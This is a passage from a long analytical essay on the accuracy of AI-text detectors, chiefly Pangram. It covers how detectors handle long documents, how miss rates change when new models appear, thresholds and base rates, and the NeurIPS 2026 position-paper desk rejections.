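deBoer was probably using version 3.3.2, since version 4 came out ten days later. Emi and colleagues describe how version 3.1 handled long documents, and the later 3.x versions probably worked in much the same way, although the company revised the algorithm in May. The network could take in 1,024 tokens at a time. For anything longer, Pangram scored overlapping windows and then used smaller windows wherever the scores were uncertain or neighbouring windows disagreed. It grouped adjacent sentences with similar scores into passages. A final step merged similar passages and removed outliers.

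A 300-word section is about 400 tokens. It is the entire input when submitted alone, but inside the essay it would make up at most about 40% of a full window on the first pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the section scores 0.80 alone, above version 3.3's 0.75 cutoff for AI text, and the surrounding text scores close to 0. A window containing both might score about 0.3, barely above the 0.25 cutoff for human text. If the windows before and after it score 0.05, the final step could discard the 0.3 as an outlier and label the whole essay human.

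The smaller pieces may have come out human because each contained too little evidence. Pangram adjusts its scores to avoid false positives, so a text needs fairly strong signs of AI before the verdict changes. On a log-odds scale, 0 means that human and AI are equally likely, and negative numbers favour human. Say that every text starts at −4 and that each 100 words of the Coates section add 2.5:

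$$-4 + 2.5 = -1.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 18\%\ \text{AI} \qquad\qquad -4 + 3 \times 2.5 = 3.5 \;\Rightarrow\; 97\%\ \text{AI}$$

One piece alone looks human, while the three together look like AI. A neural network doesn't combine evidence this simply, but the example shows that a detector can work correctly and still classify a passage differently from its parts.

Which verdict is more trustworthy depends on how the text was written. If deBoer wrote the whole essay, the other 4,700 words are useful evidence of the author's style, and the verdict on the whole essay is the better one. But if a writer had pasted 300 words from a chatbot into an otherwise human essay, the surrounding text could cause the detector to miss them. deBoer found that AI text could pass as human inside human text, and that human text could be flagged as AI inside AI text.

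The case also shows the limits of the confidence label. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which scanned whole books with version 3.3, explains that Pangram returns a label and a confidence level for each window of text. "High" therefore describes the verdict on one stretch of text as Pangram received it, and that verdict could still change if someone submitted a paragraph more or less. When including the surrounding text changes the verdict on an excerpt, it is sensible to treat the result as inconclusive, whatever confidence Pangram shows.

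deBoer also suspects that the percentage is broken, because so many texts come out as exactly 100% human or 100% AI. For short texts there is a simple explanation. The company's revision in May affected only documents of more than 450 words, which suggests that shorter ones got a single label for the whole text. The percentage could then only be 0 or 100. To test the meter, deBoer added 71 words by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph from 2017, but the result was still under 450 words, and version 3.1 couldn't reliably separate passages shorter than about 75 words anyway. Pangram 4 labels individual tokens and should give fewer all-or-nothing results.

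The accuser had singled out one section of a long essay, and the more a writer publishes, the more sections a detector could wrongly flag. *Scanning for Pangram errors* estimates the number for Stephen King, who has published about 11.4 million words. At an error rate of one in 10,000 segments, Pangram would wrongly flag about three of his passages, and a determined critic could find them.

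## How often machine writing is missed when new models appear

In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran Pangram on every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) cite this in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* as an example of scientific publishing beginning to rely on detectors. The organisers can't count the AI-written papers that Pangram labelled human, because they have no way to tell them from papers that people wrote.

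Suppose Pangram flagged exactly those 178 papers and was right about all of them. If it misses a share *m* of AI-written papers, the true number is 178/(1 − *m*). The same 178 flags would therefore mean 179 AI-written papers if Pangram misses one in 300, and 267 if it misses one in three.

### Why testers generate their own AI text

False positives are easy to count on texts from before ChatGPT, but missed AI texts are harder to count, since no publication date guarantees that a machine wrote a text. Isley and colleagues had real admissions essays from several years after ChatGPT's release but couldn't estimate how many AI-written ones the detectors missed, because they didn't know which applicants had used AI.

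Testers generate AI texts themselves and count how many a detector misses. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop*, compares this to claiming you have caught every target fish in a lake when you only caught the ones you put there. Alberto trusts Pangram when it flags a text as AI but not when it labels one human, and claims to routinely get partly AI-written drafts past it. This is an anecdote, but most tests do use text written entirely by a model, and many people don't use models that way.

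The miss rate also depends on what the tester asks for. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts and 0.23% of creative writing. It missed 1.50% of a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public ask models their own questions. Chatbot replies can be short or full of lists, which may explain the difference, but Pangram also had the least control over the requests in this sample.

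### Twenty-three models rewrite the same abstracts

In October 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno published the most detailed study of how new models affect detection. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018, divided equally among the health, life, physical and social sciences. They had 23 language models condense each abstract into bullet points and write a new abstract from those points. Fourteen of the models came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, all released between June 2023 and August 2026.

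The researchers built their own detectors by adapting RoBERTa, a small and fairly old language model. They trained each detector on these texts, using 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. They also converted dashes, quotation marks and similar characters to one plain format so that the detectors couldn't rely on typography.

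Across the 23 models, a detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of that model's other rewrites. But when a new model appears, people can submit its text before anyone has trained a detector on it. The researchers simulated this by training each detector only on the same company's earlier models. For 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor, the detector still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. It caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released a year later. The detection rate for Meta's previous model in the study, Llama 4 Maverick, was 99.2%.

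Detectors therefore don't lose accuracy steadily as they get older. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained only on Qwen2.5 caught 86% of those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. Detectors trained on newer models can also miss older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a company that replaces its old training texts with new ones could stop recognising older models.

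RoBERTa is far smaller than the model behind Pangram 4, and a larger detector might be better at detecting writing from new models. *SnapJudge* tested detectors with 9 billion parameters, each time leaving one of four recent models out of the training data and keeping the other 14. Detection of the missing model fell by only 4 to 11 percentage points on average, depending on the kind of text and the input format. This resembles what Nakajima and Mizuno found for most new models, but it doesn't rule out an occasional collapse in detection. The two collapses they found also appeared with a detector that only counts words and with other rewriting instructions.

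### Why some new models are harder to detect

Two people compared 80 of the rewrites with their originals and found that the differences depended on the model. GPT-5 added em dashes to 13 of its 40 abstracts, and Llama 4 Maverick added them to none. Llama used "we" less often than the original in 28 of its 40 abstracts, while GPT-5 did so in 7 of 40. A detector that has learned one model's patterns may find few of them in another model's text.

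Nakajima and Mizuno measured the distance between two models' vocabularies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* and *Q* be the frequencies with which the two models use each word, and let *M* be the average of the two. The divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if both models use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. In an invented example, one model (*P*) uses "show" and "reveal" half the time each, and the other (*Q*) uses "show" and "underscore" half the time each. "Show" adds nothing because its frequency is the same in *P*, *Q* and *M*. "Reveal" has a frequency of 0.5 in *P* and 0.25 in *M*, so it adds 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 to the first sum. "Underscore" adds the same amount to the second sum, so the divergence is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5.

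The researchers calculated this distance for all 253 pairs of models and compared it with how well a detector trained on one model in the pair caught text from the other. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with worse detection. It was still −0.80 after they accounted for the gap between release dates, the difference in text length and whether the models came from the same company. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose text detectors mostly missed, were the two whose vocabulary had moved furthest from their own company's earlier models.

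A correlation can't prove that the change in vocabulary caused the misses, since a new model's writing may also differ in sentence structure and organisation. But the measure could still warn detector companies on release day if retraining is urgent, since they need only a sample of the new model's writing to calculate it.

### Many detectors or one

A journal that had text from all 23 models could run 23 separate detectors and flag an abstract whenever any of them did. Nakajima and Mizuno found that this caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each detector wrongly flags about 1% of human abstracts, and these mistakes add up. If they were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.99²³, or 20.6%. The actual figure is lower because several detectors often flag the same human abstract.

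The alternative is to train one detector on a mixture of text from all 23 models, as commercial companies typically do. This detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. When the researchers trained on every available rewrite instead of one per paper, the average miss rate for Muse-Glimmer was still 37.9%, and it ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on which papers they used for training.

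The researchers also tightened the thresholds of the 23 separate detectors until together they flagged about 1% of human abstracts. This was a better compromise than the single detector, but it requires running all of them on every text. The table compares these approaches with Pangram, which the researchers tested on some of the same abstracts.

| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | GPT-5 rewrites missed | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
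|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same model | about 1% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Trained on the company's earlier models | about 1% | 73.4% | 96.2% |
| 23 detectors, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, tightened together | 1.1% | 0.6% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 4.2% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 6.5% | 79.8% |

### Pangram's misses on the rewrites

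Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each model. It wrongly flagged one human abstract. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, so "AI-assisted" counted as a detection. Even so, Pangram's miss rate was 45.2% for rewritten health abstracts and 26.5% for social science ones, with the life sciences (33.4%) and physical sciences (31.4%) in between. The average, weighted by the number of papers in each field, is about 32%.

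Of the 23 models, GPT-5 had the lowest miss rate (26 of 400 rewrites) and Muse-Glimmer had the highest (319 of 400). The other 21 averaged about 31%, so the overall result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

Muse-Glimmer came out three months after Pangram 3.3.2, so Pangram can't have trained on its output, or on that of four other models in the study that were also released later. But even if Pangram missed 80% of the rewrites by these five models, it must also have missed at least 18% of those by the 18 older models to account for its overall miss rate. New models therefore explain only some of the misses. The task may explain the rest, because the models in this study were restating a person's abstract, while the models that wrote Pangram's own academic texts may have had more freedom.

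### Whether the rewrites count as AI-assisted

Pangram treats text with very light AI editing as human, so perhaps some of these "misses" are correct under its own definition. The similarity scores in the study give this objection some support. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the embeddings of each rewrite and its original, and the average cosine similarity was 0.946 for Muse-Glimmer and 0.899 for GPT-5. These correspond to distances of 0.054 and 0.101. In the simplest version of EditLens, the method behind Pangram 3, the labels for texts at those distances would be

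$$\frac{0.054-0.03}{0.12} = 0.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.101-0.03}{0.12} \approx 0.59$$

Version 3.3 labels a text human up to a score of 0.25. By this rough calculation, a typical Muse-Glimmer rewrite would count as human and a typical GPT-5 rewrite as moderately AI-assisted, which fits the miss rates well. The calculation is only suggestive because the study used a different embedding model from the one in EditLens, and the two may give different distances for the same pair of texts.

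Even if this objection explains why Pangram labelled so many rewrites human, "fully human" is a poor description of these abstracts. The models wrote them from bullet points, so nearly all of the wording is theirs. Embeddings mainly capture meaning, which a faithful rewrite is meant to preserve. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer detected 97.4% of its rewrites, so their wording did differ recognisably from human wording. An editor who wants to know whether a model wrote the sentences would get the wrong answer from Pangram's label.

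### The GPT-5.4 episode

Pangram has often tested its detector on new models as soon as they came out. Emi wrote in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* (August 2025) that the company had so far not seen Pangram fail on any language model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, six days after Pangram 3.2 launched (Thai, *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, 2026). The next day, Masrour reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (2026) that the detector had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 samples without any training on the new model, a miss rate of 0.5%.

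Yet in *Hitting a Moving Target*, the same version missed 66% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts. With 100 abstracts, chance can't explain such a large difference. The researchers suggest that text length may have mattered, or that their abstracts and instructions were unlike Pangram's training data. Masrour's samples came from Pangram's own system for generating synthetic text, so they probably resembled its training data in everything except the model that wrote them.

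Unfamiliar instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because Pangram was nearly perfect on abstracts that older models had written under the same instructions. It seems to have worked well when either the model or the task was new, but not when both were. If so, a company's release-day test can produce excellent results without revealing a serious weakness.

In May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It released version 3.3 on May 13 and reported that detection had improved threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7. A corrected version, 3.3.2, followed on May 18 and did significantly better on the GPT-5.4 abstracts in *Hitting a Moving Target*.

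In 2026, Pangram released version 3.3 almost ten weeks after the release of GPT-5.4. Its release-day test had given it little reason to update sooner. Pangram worked much faster after OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, generating new training data the next day and putting a retrained detector into use by May 17.

### The limits of retraining

Generating text from a new model is fairly easy, at least for a company with a system for it. It is much harder to find recent text that people certainly wrote without AI, so detector companies rely on older writing, which may no longer resemble what people write today.

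*Hitting a Moving Target* simulated this problem by pretending that everyone had started using language models after 2010. A small detector trained on human abstracts from 2010 mistook 14.1% of human sentences from that year for AI writing, and 26.6% of those from 2020. These rates are high because the detector judged single sentences, so they are weak evidence of Pangram's error rate on whole documents. The increase is still a concern because retraining on new AI text alone wouldn't fix it.

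The researchers propose letting a detector adapt to the unlabelled texts it receives. A detector might miss a single text from a new model, but it could pick out a group of submissions that resemble each other and differ from known human writing. In their tests, an ordinary detector trained on text from Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Detectors that adapted to unlabelled text did about as well as ones trained on the model being detected, or better. The method needs a batch of texts in which the new model appears often enough. Pangram could collect one from its users' submissions, but a teacher with a single suspicious essay couldn't use the method.

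### Pangram 4 and later versions

Glickenhaus and colleagues say that Pangram 4 generalises better to unfamiliar text than version 3. Kharisma reports that, in the company's tests, Pangram 4's miss rate ranged from 0.130% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605% for Grok 4.3. The rate for Google's Gemini models fell from 5.138% with version 3.3.2 to 0.498% with Pangram 4. The company found no meaningful correlation between a model's release date and its miss rate.

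That last result offers limited reassurance. Nakajima and Mizuno also found no significant correlation between miss rate and release date for version 3.3.2, yet its miss rates ranged from 6.5% to 79.8%. A detector can fail badly on one new model even if it doesn't generally miss newer models more often. A model's release date matters mainly in relation to the detector's last training run, and the company could test version 4 only on models that already existed.

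Nakajima and Mizuno's study doesn't include version 4. Version 3.3.2 was still the default for software connecting to Pangram when they ran their tests in September 2026, and the company retired it at the end of that month. The closest thing to an independent rerun is in *SnapJudge*, which gave both versions the same passages from mathematical papers. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, had each received a paper with one passage missing and written a replacement. Counting Mixed as a correct verdict, the two versions missed these shares:

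| Passages in LaTeX, the source format of the papers | Pangram 3.3.2 | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 41.9% | 20.3% |
| Mathematical proofs | 86.6% | 63.7% |

Version 4 is clearly better, but it still missed a fifth of the prose. Most readers have only a paper's PDF, and on text extracted from PDFs the detector missed 30.6% of the prose. That rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model. Pangram warns users about text full of mathematics, so these miss rates are probably higher than they would be for news articles or essays. Desai and colleagues tested more ordinary kinds of writing and found that version 4.1 missed about 3% of fully AI-written texts. That is a good result, but it is about nine times the miss rate Pangram advertised for version 4.

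## Thresholds, base rates and what a verdict proves

An error rate describes how a detector performs on texts of known origin. A teacher or editor has only the verdict and wants to work out the origin. To do that, they need the detector's false positive and false negative rates and an estimate of how common AI writing is among the texts they screen.

### Moving the threshold

Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago measured how both error rates change with the threshold. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers ran all the passages through Pangram (a version from May 2025), GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open detector trained on the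 output of GPT-2, a much older model.

The first number in each cell below is the share of human passages the detector flagged, and the second is the share of Claude Opus 4's passages it missed.

| Detector | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% / 1.2% | 0% / 2.2% | 0% / 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% / 29.9% | 0.11% / 37.3% | 0.11% / 42.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% / 2.9% | 0.71% / 2.9% | 0.71% / 3.0% |
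| Open detector | 97.7% / 0.2% | 95.0% / 0.6% | 89.9% / 2.1% |

Raising Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 more than halved its false positives but made it miss another 12% of the Claude passages. GPTZero's rates barely changed because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1. The open detector missed very little AI text only because it labeled almost all text as AI.

The study is better known for Pangram's near-zero error rates, which come from a different calculation. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages flagged. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels. The researchers chose them using the same passages they used to measure the error rates, so those rates are best-case figures. A customer who used a threshold of 0.5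 for every genre would have seen no false positives and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model.

Even with the best thresholds, short texts were harder:

| Passages | Pangram: human flagged | Pangram: AI missed | GPTZero: human flagged | GPTZero: AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 790–970 words) | 0% | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–3.2% |
| News and blogs (about 200–460 words) | 0–0.1% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–4.5% |
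| Reviews (about 80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 1.0–2.4% | 0.5–7.0% |
| Passages under 50 words | 0–2.5% | 0–22% | 0–3.3% | 0–44% |

The 22% is only two of nine very short news passages. Some of the short AI texts were also unrealistic, in that nobody would submit them as their own work. In one example the researchers print, Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke.

A threshold that works for long texts can fail badly on short ones. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more, just as ten coin tosses come up 70% heads far more often than a thousand do. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the effect. Suppose a threshold flags a share α of human passages that are *n*₀ tokens long. If human text has the same average score at every length, the share it flags at *n* tokens is

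$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *z* is about 2.33 when α is 1%. A threshold that flags 1% of 200-token human passages would flag 5% of those with 100 tokens and 12% of those with 50.

In a test on real text, Janga and Zhan set Binoculars to flag 5% of 200-token human passages. At that threshold, it flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. By contrast, a simpler detector flagged only 1% of the 10-token passages, because short human passages had lower average scores. The researchers suggest setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths and giving no verdict at lengths where the detector catches too little AI text to be useful. When they required a detector to catch 80% of AI text, none of the three they tested, which did not include Pangram, could give a verdict on any passage of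 up to 200 tokens.

Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, and none of the novels or résumés. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. The rewriting could damage the text. One rewritten passage attributes its advice to "The Council of Mayo Clinic", which the AI original doesn't mention.

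Pangram's success against one humanizer in 2025 is weak evidence that it would succeed against others. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, from August 2026, Pangram missed more than 96% of AI-written scientific abstracts after they were humanized.

### Limiting false accusations first

A score of 0.8 from one detector does not mean the same as 0.8 from another, so comparing detectors at the same threshold is unfair. Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide the largest share of human texts it will accept being wrongly flagged as AI, which they call a policy cap. The institution then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on a collection of human texts, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. A school might choose a very low cap because a false accusation does serious harm, while a website fighting fake reviews might accept a higher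 one.

The shares of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed under three caps were:

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Open detector | 99.7% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

GPTZero went from useless to good when the cap on the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 1%. About 14 of the human passages apparently got the same top score as the AI passages, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them would flag nothing. Which detector ranks second therefore depends on the cap.

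An institution that caps a detector's false positive rate also needs enough human texts to check that the detector meets the cap. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but with 1,992 human passages, even one false positive is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram wrongly flagged one passage, so its measured rate was five times the cap, but the sample was too small to show whether its true rate was above or below 0.01%.

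### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 texts, of which 100 are AI-written, and the detector catches all 100. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human texts, so about half of its flags are wrong. With a rate of 0.01%, it flags about one human text, and about one flag in a hundred is wrong.

In general, let *b* be the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the share of AI texts that the detector misses. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written is

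$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The table shows the share of flags that are wrong if the detector misses nothing:

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

With these numbers, a detector that is "99% accurate" can be wrong in half the cases where it flags a text as AI-written. This is why Pangram's very low false positive rate matters much more than a small increase in the share of AI text it catches.

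In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), a team that included Pangram's founders, ran Pangram 2.0 on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them AI or Mixed. It also flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags on the 2025 articles, or one in a hundred, would be wrong.

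The false positive rate has to be one measured on the kind of text being checked. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.49% of human-written poems in the company's own test, so a poetry magazine where 1% of submissions are AI-written could expect about a third of its flags to be wrong.

The base rate also has to fit the case. If a student wrote an essay by hand in a supervised exam, the chance of AI use might be one in 100,000 before anyone runs a detector. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, about ten out of eleven flags on such essays would be wrong.

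### How much a clean result proves

The chance that a text is AI-written although the detector labelled it human is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{human verdict}) = \frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 20% of the texts are AI-written and false positives are negligible. The miss rates below come from Pangram's own test of version 4 and from Epoch AI's tests of version 3.3.2, in which models imitated particular authors. In Epoch AI's rates, a verdict of Mixed counts as a miss.

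| AI texts screened | Missed | Chance that a text labelled human is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram's English test set | 0.34% | 0.08% |
| Imitations of particular authors | 10% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations of scientific writing | 48% | 11% |

In the last row, a clean result lowers the probability that a text is AI-written only from 20% to 11%. Among 10,000 such texts, the detector would pass 960 of the 2,000 AI texts along with the 8,000 human ones.

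A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by (1 − *m*)/*f*, where *m* is the share of AI texts the detector misses and *f* is its false positive rate. A clean result divides those odds by (1 − *f*)/*m*. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 0.34%, a flag multiplies the odds by about 10,000 and a clean result divides them by about 290. If the miss rate is 48%, a flag still multiplies the odds by 5,200, but a clean result only halves them.

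A flag from a detector with few false positives therefore remains strong evidence even when the detector misses a lot of AI text. The value of a clean result as evidence depends on the miss rate, which varies with the model and the request. A dishonest writer can raise the miss rate by choosing both carefully, and an editor who receives a clean result usually doesn't know which row of the table applies.

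### Many texts, many chances

If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* independent texts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied asks for five essays, and their main measure is whether the detector flagged at least one. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag at least one essay from 4.9% of honest applicants, or 366 people if all 7,462 applicants had been honest. At 0.01%, the number would be about four.

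This doesn't undermine the study's finding that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one AI-written essay. Isley and colleagues used the same measure for applicants before ChatGPT, who also had five chances of being falsely flagged, and almost none were.

An honest student who writes 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of being flagged at least once if the false positive rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance if it is 0.01%. To keep this chance below 1%, a university needs a rate of about 0.025% per essay. It could instead wait for a second flagged essay before acting, but this helps less if false flags cluster on the same writer.

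### Whether a second detector adds evidence

A second detector may not be a reliable check on the first, because both are trained on similar collections of human and AI writing and may well wrongly flag the same human texts. The 23 detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained often wrongly flagged the same abstracts. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, they will both flag only one human text in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but more if they tend to flag the same texts.

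Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Since Pangram's labels were split evenly, random labels would have matched about half of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.882 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement.

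The agreement rate depends heavily on the mix of articles labelled human and AI. Pangram labelled far more of the full newspaper collection human than AI. With those proportions, the same results would give about 97% agreement overall, but almost a third of the articles GPTZero flagged as AI would be ones Pangram had labelled human.

GPTZero probably missed AI text in most of the 108 articles in the lower row, which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. If GPTZero was right about them, more than a fifth of Pangram's AI labels were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its 5 false flags in 5,029 older articles. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors disagreed because they treat mixed texts differently. But the study counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI, so GPTZero had called these articles simply human.

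The comparison can't show whether the two detectors make independent mistakes, because nobody knows who wrote the articles. A test would take human texts that Pangram wrongly flags and count how many of them GPTZero also flags. Pangram wrongly flags so few human texts that it would be hard to collect enough. For now, a second flag adds some confidence, but less than multiplying the two false positive rates would suggest.

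A human reader's mistakes are probably more independent, but also much more frequent. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays, about half of which GPTZero had flagged. GPTZero had flagged 68% of the essays the staff thought were probably AI, so a reader's suspicion only about doubled the odds that an essay had been flagged.

### The NeurIPS position papers

The 178 papers that NeurIPS rejected were position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The rules for this track let authors use AI "only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". NeurIPS set this limit because AI text is often slick but can depart from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to do the checking that the authors skipped (*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS, 2026). Some authors do verify every line, but a reviewer can't tell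 who they are.

The track's chairs used Pangram 3.3.2 and scored each paper by the share of its windows above 0.75, the cutoff for AI text. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a little AI text could cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change protected authors but missed more AI text, since only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored at least 90% with the smaller windows.

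The chairs then rejected papers on these grounds:

| Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another paper rejected without review | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors had declared no AI use, or had declared nothing | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% but did not meet a further condition. Their authors could keep them under consideration by providing a version history that showed what they had written before using AI.

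It is very unlikely that many of the 178 papers were written without AI. A paper written without AI would reach these scores only if the detector wrongly flagged most of its windows, and none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 reached 50%. That result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.9% per paper. If 700 of the submissions followed the rules, that rate would lead to at most about 13 wrongful rejections, and a rate of 0.1% would lead to fewer than one. However, the chairs report this check only for the larger windows but based their decisions on the smaller ones.

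The evidence that the authors broke the rule is much weaker, because the rule permits copy-editing and a model can copy-edit every paragraph of a paper. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten 2022 papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, even heavy ones, but ten passages are too few to rule out a flag rate of 26%. By contrast, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts and 80% of recent ones after light AI editing. That study used a lower threshold, 0.5, and its "light" edits may have changed more of the text than the chairs' edits did. Still, some of the rejected authors could have written their papers themselves and had a model polish them throughout.

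Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports that critics of the decision accused the chairs of circular reasoning. The complaint best fits the last row of the table, where an author who truthfully declares no AI use can lose a paper at a score of 50%, while one who admits some use is safe up to 80%. The declaration counts against the author only if the score is right, so it can't also be separate evidence that the score is right. The second row has a similar problem, because two flagged papers by the same author may reflect one mistake about that author's style.

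PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that a rejected researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%. The researcher concedes that the scores don't show who wrote those papers. They don't show that Pangram was wrong either, but a 69% score would have been enough for rejection if the authors had declared no AI use.

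There was normally no right of appeal for the 178 papers, although drafts would have been better evidence than a second scan. The chairs argue that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of distinguishing more finely between careful and careless users of AI. Pangram itself recommends more caution, at least in schools. Its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares the product to a metal detector, whose alarm is a reason to look further and not grounds for an arrest.

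Other conferences did look further. The organisers of ICLR 2026 said they would use detectors only to select papers for people to examine, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because their designated reviewers had used language models after agreeing not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers did not use general AI-text detectors and that a person checked every case.

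Editors can also interview authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the chief editors of the machine-learning journal TMLR, offered interviews about ten papers that were due for rejection without review. Authors turned up to discuss seven of them. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that in three cases they couldn't answer basic questions about the paper, such as what a symbol meant. An interview tests whether authors understand and stand behind their paper, which a detector can't do. But Shah held only seven interviews in two weeks, while the NeurIPS chairs had 301 papers under suspicion.

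## Steering a model with instructions and writing samples

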